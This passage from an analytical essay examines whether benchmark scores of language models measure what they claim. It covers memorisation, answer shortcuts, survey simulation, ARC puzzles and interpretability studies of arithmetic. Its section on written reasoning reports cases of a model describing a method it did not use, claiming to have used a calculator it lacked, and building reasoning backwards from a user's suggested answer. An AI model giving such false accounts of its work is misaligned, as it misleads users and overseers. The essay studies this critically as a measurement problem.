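Lin recommends that researchers develop "computational analogs" of psychological constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. For anxiety, he suggests a pattern of uncertain wording, negative language and hesitation, and for conscientiousness, systematically structured answers and formatting that stays consistent with a goal. An analog of introspection would be a model's ability to monitor, control and accurately report on its own activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

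The introspection analog is defined by process, because the model's report has to depend on its activations. Researchers could test this by changing an activation and checking whether the report changes accordingly. A model that only repeated what people write about introspection would fail this test.

The anxiety analog is more doubtful. If it consists only of uncertain wording, negative language and hesitation, it cannot explain why the model writes hesitantly. Lin asks what evidence would show that an analog preserves explanatory structure and does not merely relabel patterns in text. Researchers could look for an internal state that produces all three features, alter it, and see whether the features change together. They could also check whether the state has other effects that anxiety has in people, such as risk avoidance. If they found no such state, a total for the three features would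 be an index, like socioeconomic status.

### Whether the process must be human

Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the processes that connect an attribute to the scores need not be human. Mercury and electronic thermometers respond to heat in different ways, but both measure temperature.

Human-like processing matters only if the definition of the attribute includes it. The balance scale problems from the previous section could serve as a test of three different attributes:

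| Attribute | What a model must do to have it |
|---|---|
| Predicts which way the beam tips | give the right answers by any method |
| Compares the products of weight and distance | multiply and compare, as a person or a machine could |
| Reasons about balances as children do | use the rules children use, including the wrong ones |

A model that always multiplied correctly would have the first two attributes but not the third. Researchers who want to use a model to explain how children think need evidence for the third. Lin likewise asks for the strongest evidence when someone claims that a model's processes help explain human cognition. A company that wants to know which way its beams will tip needs evidence only for the first.

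Block also did not require human processes. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work very differently from ours. For example, one kind of mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, while another first translates them into an artificial language that makes their logic plain. Block thought it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. He claimed only that at least one kind of processing, such as looking up every reply, cannot produce intelligent behaviour. A definition based on process can therefore exclude some methods without requiring a particular one. Such a definition of reasoning could exclude the model with stored answers but accept the one that tries numbers in an equation.

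Deciding which methods to exclude is harder. Block also described a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body, and so types exactly what you would type. He thought this machine was not intelligent either, though he admitted the case needed some discussion. But the simulation would contain a counterpart of each step in your thinking, and each would lead to the next, so a definition of reasoning in terms of such steps would seem to include it. The causal account cannot settle this, because people could agree completely about what caused the machine's replies and still disagree about whether to call the process reasoning.

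## Scores reached by memorisation or shortcuts

One way to look for memorisation is to reword a benchmark's questions and see whether scores fall. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with six models and about 100 questions on history, law, computer science, mathematics, biology and ethics from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. GPT-4o, one of the six models, wrote two new versions of each question, a paraphrase that asked the same thing in different words and an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. For example, an indirect question about Napoleon might refer to the French emperor who lost at Waterloo.

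| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.677 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.529 | 0.469 | 0.490 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.260 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.677 | 0.573 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.833 | 0.698 | 0.688 |

Average accuracy fell from 0.615 on the originals to 0.564 on the paraphrases and 0.545 on the indirect questions. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that the models rely partly on familiar wording.

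GPT-4o's scores went up after rewording, but this may be because its original score comes from a different set of questions. Sixteen of the 18 scores in the table correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 96. The exceptions are the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so these two models probably answered a different set of originals. In the paper's breakdown by subject, the six models average 0.660 on the originals, compared with 0.615 in the table. If that breakdown uses the same 96 questions for every model, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini must have averaged about 0.69 on them. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on both reworded versions. If it also beat it on the originals, its score fell after rewording, like most of the others. If the rise is real, it might mean that GPT-4o doesn't depend on the original wording, or that it processes its own prose more easily.

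DeepSeek-R1's scores are also hard to interpret because the scoring program may have failed to read many of its answers. Its 0.292 is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, and a capable model should do much better.

### What rewording can show

Rewording can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. "A baker fills six trays with twelve rolls each" might become "someone who makes bread fills half a dozen trays with a dozen rolls each", and the respondent now has to know what a dozen is. The indirect questions all add a step like this. Rewording can also accidentally change the right answer. Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, where a small detail of the case can decide the answer.

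Reddy M and Karmakar instead attribute the large falls in law and ethics to contamination. They searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them online together with the right answer. But they searched for only nine questions per subject, and the humanities, which include ethics, had the lowest rate of the four broad categories, at 10.3%. Their evidence linking contamination to the falls is weak.

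A better design would include new questions that no model can have seen. Suppose rewording lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 70% on leaked questions, and from 75% to 65% on new questions of the same kind. Rewording by itself seems to lower accuracy by about 10 points, so recall of the original wording probably accounts for only the other 10. Without the new questions, the whole 20-point drop would look like the effect of recall.

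A score that stays the same after rewording does not prove that the model used the intended process either. One of the five imagined models in the previous section recognised a problem about a baker's rolls even when it was rewritten to be about a florist's roses. Another chose its answer by the wording of the options, so rewording only the question would not affect it. A stable score suggests that the model does not need the exact words of the question, but it could still be answering in many different ways.

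On the causal account, the results on the reworded questions give some support to the claim that MMLU tests knowledge. Five of the six models still scored far above 0.25, and knowledge of the subjects is the obvious explanation. Messick would treat the drops in score as evidence about generalizability and would be more cautious about comparing models because of them. Qwen3-235B led DeepSeek-V3 by 15.6 points on the original questions but by 7.3 on the indirect ones.

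### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug report from an open-source project. A model reads the report, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024, and many companies used it to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting the scores.

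Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The engineers looked only at problems that o3 found difficult, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs might score only about 84%. The best published scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for improvement.

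A model that has seen the original repair can pass a faulty test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and found that all three could reproduce some of the repairs or problem descriptions. GPT-5 had access to the right answers and might have revealed them in its questions. Another model therefore checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

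GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too. Whether this kind of recall is a fault in the measurement depends on whether the attribute being measured is skill at repairing unfamiliar code or at maintaining Django.

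Skill surely affects the scores, since a model that could not program would fail nearly every problem. On the loose reading of the causal condition, the benchmark is therefore still valid for programming skill. But if one leading model scores 80% and another 86%, the difference may well come from how many repairs each has seen. The same problem arose in the earlier calculation with leaked items, where the less skilled of two close rivals scored higher.

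Both of Messick's kinds of irrelevant variance occur here, because the faulty tests make the benchmark too hard and exposure to the repairs makes it too easy. Messick would also ask how people use the scores. OpenAI tracks progress in programming under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI, so a distorted score could lead the company to misjudge a risk. Messick would count that against the validity of this use. A causal theorist would also want OpenAI to stop using the benchmark this way, but would call the benchmark a valid test that had become a bad one.

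### Answering without the question

Students could answer many SAT reading questions without the passages, and some models can answer multiple-choice items without even seeing the question. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the four answer options for 11,990 items from an exam for Ukrainian judges.

A model can beat chance on such a test just by preferring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the items he eventually kept, and A was right slightly more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would earn from its habits alone,

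h = q_A g_A + q_B g_B + q_C g_C + q_D g_D,

where q is how often the model chooses a letter and g is how often that letter is right. For Llama, h is 0.287 and the actual score was 0.292, so the model got almost nothing from reading the options.

He also tried to remove the items that models could answer without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times without the question, with the options in random orders, and he dropped the items it got right at least five times. That left 8,128 items, on which Haiku scored 0.204. GPT-5.6 still scored 0.515 on them without the question, 26.5 points more than its answering habits alone would produce. The same margin was 24.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was small or absent for the other 14 models he tested on these items.

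The exam has been public since 2024, so the models might have remembered the answers. To check, Ovcharov hid one of the wrong options and asked the models for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the wording in 8.6% of suitable cases, and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But without seeing the question, they answered these items no better than the rest. Recall therefore seems unlikely to explain their scores. A strong model trained before 2024 would have been a better check, but none was available.

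Knowledge of the law is a more likely explanation. One item asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognise the legal phrase without reading the question. The shortcut depends partly on the attribute the exam is meant to measure. On the causal account, the exam could therefore be valid for knowledge of Ukrainian law, but a high score would be weaker evidence that a model can find the rule that settles a particular question. Messick would reach a similar conclusion under his substantive aspect, since some respondents can evidently skip a process they are usually assumed to use.

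Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, give another reason not to treat all such success as cheating. They gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks and studied some of the models' written reasoning. The models often guessed at the missing question and then answered it. On school science items, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model chose the right answer, but only 9% of the cases where it chose a wrong one. Freedle and Kostin had made a similar point about students who worked out what a missing passage was about.

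Other strategies had nothing to do with science. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. A model that saw only the options chose the car engine because the other three are found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the right answer from the engine to a gas stove, the model no longer chose it.

### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. When they left out the images without telling the models, the models still reached 70% to 80% of their accuracy with the images. The models often described images they had never received.

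These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, keeping 71% of its score. Guessing among the five options would earn about 20%. If we subtract 20 points from both scores, GPT-5.1 still kept 57% of its advantage over guessing.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers had kept these test questions out of its training, and the model they started with was older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's makers write questions and answers.

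Nothing in an X-ray can affect this model's answers, so its score cannot measure skill at reading X-rays. The same questions may still be a valid test for radiologists, whose answers probably depend on what the X-rays show.

Asadi and colleagues suggest removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. But this also removes questions that the models answered by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), even if every question required the image. On MicroVQA, the procedure removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. In the remaining questions, the answer that seems plausible from the text is wrong, so a model that relies even partly on the text does worse than one that guesses. Claude Haiku's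 score of 0.204 on the filtered judges' exam probably has the same cause.

A fairer test would ask each question about two images that require different answers. A model that ignored the images would have no basis for changing its answer, and the same answer could be right for at most one of them. This test is also closer to what the causal account requires, because the tester changes the image, one possible cause of the answer, and keeps the text the same.

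Removing the question text can show where the clues are. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that models beat chance on six video benchmarks without the videos, but not when the question was also removed. The clues in those benchmarks therefore come from the question and options together, whereas in the judges' exam the options alone were often enough to pick the right answer.

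### Questionnaires that the models had not memorised

Some researchers ask language models to fill in surveys in place of people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models against the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, role and sector, and had to answer as each employee would.

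To check for memorisation, they asked the models for the exact wording of the Lithuanian items. No model could reproduce more than 4.7% of them, and 22 could reproduce none. Recall also had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how closely a model's answers resembled people's. Memorising the items would not have helped much anyway, because the questionnaire's text does not include any particular manager's answers.

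The researchers scored the resemblance from 0 to 1 on five components and combined these into an overall score. For comparison, they used a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model. It copies how often people gave each answer and how their answers correlate, then generates new answers at random. When they fitted it to all 263 employees, it scored higher than every language model on three components: the frequency of each answer, the correlations between items, and reliability. This gave it an unfair advantage, because they scored it against the same data they had fitted it to. The table shows the results when they fitted it only to the 163 employees whose profiles the models did not receive.

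| | Overall | Answer frequencies | Correlations | Reliability | Indirect effect | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.990 | 0.707 | 0.672 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.382 |
| Best language model | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.520 |

The copula now roughly equals the best language model overall, but it clearly beats all 37 models only on answer frequency. The best model does better on group differences and on the indirect effect, which is how much attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. But it scores 0.998 on the indirect effect, while the employees' real answers score 0.707. A model cannot represent the employees better than their own answers do, so at least part of its lead must be luck.

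A method with no understanding of work can therefore do about as well as the best model, so a high score is poor evidence that a model understands how people feel about their jobs. On the causal account, the models' answers are also at best a very indirect measure of the employees' engagement, even if nobody could find any trace of memorisation. Suppose two employees have the same profile but one is much more engaged. Their own answers will differ, but a model given only the profile cannot tell them apart. Differences in engagement can affect the model's answers only if they also change the profile, for example through a promotion.

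Messick would look at how the answers relate to other measures and at what people want to use them for. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each model's answers to build a formula that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. On average, the formulas did worse than predicting average performance for everyone, while a formula based on real people's answers accounted for 28% of the variance. However, the models usually got the direction of the main relationships right. Messick might therefore accept their answers for planning a study but not as a replacement for the survey.

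### Right answers from unintended rules

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The respondent has to apply that rule to an extra grid. ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked the models to state the rule as well as produce the grid.

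The models usually received the grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. A different choice of numbers for the colours could have made the rule give a wrong answer.

With the grids in this form, and able to run code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73%. About 27% of o3's right grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% of people's. The researchers could not classify another 19% of the rules that people gave. If all of those missed the concept too, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than it looks.

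A model could also work out the grid one way and describe it another. The stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a match doesn't show how the model found its answer. When they ran each model three times on a sample of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the puzzles.

When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, the scores understated how well they understood the puzzles. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the right rule and still fail to apply it.

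If the attribute is the ability to solve these puzzles, a rule about colour numbers is as good as any other rule that works. If the attribute is human-like abstract reasoning, the scores depend on it, but also on number tricks in one format and poor vision in the other. Messick asked for this kind of evidence about processes, and here it would make him less confident in both the high and the low scores.

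Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles of the same kind, so models could not have memorised the answers. They made 1,600, each with ten grids to solve instead of the usual few. The best model they tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either knew a puzzle's rule and always applied it correctly or got every grid wrong, the two figures would be equal. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The result lies between these extremes, perhaps because models often find a rule that works for some grids but not others. Mistakes in applying the right rule could also explain part of it.

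### Problems nobody had solved

A famous open problem has no known solution for a model to memorise. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

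The shortcuts described above would not have helped either, because there were no options to compare and a checking program does not accept an argument that merely looks plausible. Claude presumably recalled many known theorems and methods, but mathematicians do that too, and it is part of what people mean by knowing mathematics. The proof is hard to explain if language models only repeat answers from their training data.

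The proof is much less informative about Claude's contribution. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem, then moving to one that might allow him to combine two ideas. He says Claude suggested something essential to a late stage of the proof. The success was therefore the joint work of a mathematician and a model. To find out how much depended on Claude, researchers could give the same guidance to a weaker model, or give Claude the problem without any guidance.

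A finished proof also doesn't record the failed attempts. Claude might have followed a plan, or tried a huge number of combinations until one worked. Reading the proof is unlikely to show which, since no readable version exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

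If an attribute is defined by outcomes, such as being able to help an expert prove a major new theorem, the proof is excellent evidence of it, and a causal theorist and Messick could both accept it. Messick pointed out in 1975 that a child who fails to spell a word may not have heard it. A success is much harder to explain away when the respondent could not have copied or guessed the answer. But both Messick and the causal theorist would want more evidence before concluding that Claude reasons as mathematicians do. Messick would also want to know how often Claude succeeds on other open problems, which a single proof cannot show.

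The proof also doesn't make Claude's scores on older benchmarks more trustworthy. A model that can solve new problems may still answer familiar ones from memory, just as a mathematician who could work out 7 × 8 normally remembers the answer.

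## Evidence from inside a model

Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can change one step of its computation and see whether its answer changes. The model turns a question into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each of its layers modifies in turn. A researcher can overwrite some of these numbers partway through and let the model finish. The test item stays the same and only a suspected cause of the answer changes, which is the kind of experiment the causal account requires. Psychologists can rarely run such experiments, since nobody can replace one step of a person's mental arithmetic.

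### Changing a step but not the question

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

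To find out, the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate the first. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or state capitals. Tracing how the features influenced one another suggested that the original model worked out the state first. The researchers then tested this in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

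Researchers can test other mechanisms in the same way. They propose a mechanism, find the activations that would carry it out, change them, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The prediction should be precise because damage to almost any important part of a model can make its answers wrong, so a specific predicted answer like "Sacramento" is much better evidence than just any wrong answer.

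Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have used both a two-step inference and a shortcut to reach the same answer. The five models in the earlier example each used only one method, but for a real model we may have to ask how much each process contributed to an answer.

### Adding numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. Nine quantities describe a number *a* in this way: *a* itself, and

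cos(2πa / T) and sin(2πa / T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To add two numbers, the models seem to add their angles. On the dial with 10 marks, 36 is at the 6 mark, at 216°, and 59 is at the 9 mark, at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, where the mark is 5, the last digit of 95.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one problem, such as 12 + 59, and replaced its activations for the first number with those from another problem, such as 36 + 59. They measured how much this raised the model's logit for the answer 95, which is the score the model converts into a probability. They then repeated the experiment, inserting only the part of the activations that the nine quantities could reproduce. For comparison, they also tried a polynomial and a standard statistical summary of the activations made of principal components. The table gives the increase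 in the logit for GPT-J, one of the three models, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

| Calculation | Actual activations | Size and dials | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition, the nine quantities had 86% of the effect of the actual activations. When the researchers fitted the dials to the numbers in a random order, inserting the result had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the success. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, and the principal components did better. The model probably uses other information about numbers for that calculation.

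Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the process through GPT-J's 28 layers. Some components copy the two numbers to the end of the problem, the middle layers combine them, and later layers convert the result into an answer. The researchers have good evidence of the inputs and outputs of the step that combines the two angles, but they could not isolate the step itself or show how it works. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

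The interventions matter because the same circular patterns can appear in systems that cannot use them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in many kinds of language model, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out a number's last digit from a model's representation of it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer, the usual kind of language model today. It did no better than chance for an older kind of network trained on the same text, although that network's ten-number pattern was stronger. Interventions are still needed when a probe succeeds, because a model may contain information that it does not use.

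### Two paths to the same sum

Lindsey and colleagues describe addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku differently. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. The second path relies on a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Even a model that calculates an answer may therefore recall part of it, as people do.

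The same feature is active in text that contains no sums. In one example, the model had to give the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model could add 36 to 59 and write 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a general way of adding last digits and does not rely only on stored answers to familiar sums.

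Other researchers think that models add with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a sum in a certain range or a number that leaves a certain remainder when divided. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, also mentions evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be a heuristic, part of a dial, or part of Lindsey and colleagues' last-digit path.

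The disagreement makes little difference if we define arithmetic skill as getting the right answer. If we define it as adding by the school method, carrying from one column to the next, neither the dials nor the two paths match that definition.

### Explaining wrong answers

Evidence from inside a model can also show which part of an item caused a mistake. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and might have moved six places around it.

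The researchers showed this by moving activations between questions. When they inserted activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They also found 28 neurons in one layer that contribute to addition in all the tasks they studied. Switching these neurons off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer instead cut it only to 86%.

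Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14. The dial account predicts this kind of error, because the dial with two marks separates neighbouring numbers.

The model often failed to say which month comes twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues moved activations from month questions the model had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total, such as 30, in 63% of cases. It could add the numbers but not convert the total into a month. If someone used these questions to test addition, many low scores would be due to the conversion, an example of Messick's construct-irrelevant variance.

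Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for a similar issue in word problems. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, computer code and short stories, and found a small set of neurons that contributed to the answers in every format. They then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

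The researchers conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures occur when the circuit is in the wrong state. This is plausible, but the repair doesn't show what originally caused the failure. They copied activations from the later layers, where a probe can already read the answer, so they may have supplied the model with the right answer. The model might have misread the story, chosen the wrong operation or miscalculated. Researchers could distinguish these causes by copying activations from earlier layers, where the model has read the problem but not yet solved it.

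Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, come closer to a theory of response behaviour. They studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in the model Qwen3-4B, whose wrong digits are often off by one. They propose that the model does not work out each carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

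If the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, it should make most of its mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. When Φ is 0.98, the estimate will be above 1 about 34% of the time, and the model will carry 1 when it should carry 0. When Φ is 0.5, this will almost never happen. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number.

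The theory also explains how a difference between models could affect their answers. A model with half as much noise would make the mistake at 0.98 only about 21% of the time. Like the balance scale theory, this theory predicts which items will be difficult and what the wrong answers will be. But most of the evidence comes from one model, and Wen and colleagues think the amount of noise depends partly on how hard the task is. To explain the differences in a set of benchmark scores, they would have to estimate the noise in many models and show that it predicts each model's errors on new sums.

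### Written reasoning as thinking aloud

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can ask any model afterwards how it reached an answer. Both kinds of account resemble what people say when asked to think aloud, and have similar weaknesses. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign that the model had used this method. The model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it learned to add in a different way, so there is no reason its explanation should match its calculation.

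Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can produce that answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Lindsey and colleagues examined three examples of such reasoning. In the first, the model was asked for the square root of 0.64 and wrote that the square root of 64 is 8. Its activations showed that it had worked this out.

In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no evidence of any calculation, though they could not rule one out because their method misses part of what happens inside the model.

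In the third, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned that they had already got 4 as the final answer. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4 or for division by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new number. Similar suggestions did not change the model's answer to the square root problem.

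This matters for benchmarks that give credit for reasoning as well as answers. A model that has memorised a leaked answer might construct steps that lead to it, as this model did with the user's answer. Reasoning that looks correct would then be poor evidence that the model had solved the problem. But three chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as proof that a mechanism can occur, and say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

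*Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) proposes a more careful way to use written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compare models' reasoning with criteria set in advance, as psychologists do when they study people thinking aloud. They use the results to build a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each test item requires.

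One of their items is 4 4/12 − 2 7/12. The usual solution is to borrow from the 4 to get 3 16/12, subtract to get 1 9/12, and simplify to 1 3/4. An expert's table lists four skills for this item: subtracting fractions, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing. A model solves the item and labels each step with the skill it uses. The researchers compare these labels with the expert's table and read the steps wherever the two disagree.

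Zhang and colleagues first tested four models on ten variations of this item. Three solved every problem and labelled all four skills each time. GPT-4o mini solved only five but labelled all four skills on eight, so on at least three problems it named every skill and still got the wrong answer. On six other problems that did not require all four skills, the models' usual labels matched at least 23 of the 24 entries in the expected table. Always listing all four would have matched only 15, so the models were not simply doing that.

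The labels were less consistent on 11 items from an established test. They matched 81% of the expert's entries on average, compared with 88% when the models filled in the table without solving the items. On average, about 41% of the entries varied across 100 repeated runs, even though three of the models got at least 98% of the answers right. Some labels also depended on the instructions. For example, when the researchers removed their labelling rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed most of the labels those rules had affected.

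Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed the text that models wrote, not the computation behind it. The instructions also named the skills, so a model could attach suitable labels to its steps regardless of how it found the answer. Researchers could test whether a model relies on a written step by editing that step. If they changed 3 16/12 to 3 17/12 and let the model continue, a model that relied on that step should answer 1 5/6. If it still answered 1 3/4, it either corrected the change or found the answer in another way. This experiment would not require access to the model's activations.

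### From one mechanism to a whole benchmark

Most of these studies concern a single operation, and Freiesleben doubts that such findings are much evidence about a capability as broad as reasoning. Even a complete account of how models add might not explain why some add better than others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found dials in all three of their models, but the models solved 77%, 81% and 98% of the sums. The shared mechanism cannot by itself explain that difference. The evidence that the model represents the sum itself on the dials was also weakest in the most accurate model.

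Suppose that solving a word problem requires a model to read it correctly, choose the right operations and calculate. Two models each read 95% of problems correctly and get 99% of calculations right, but one chooses the right operations 90% of the time and the other 70%. If the steps are independent, the first model will score about 85% (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99) and the second about 66%. The gap comes entirely from choosing operations, so researchers who understood only how the models calculate could not explain any of it.

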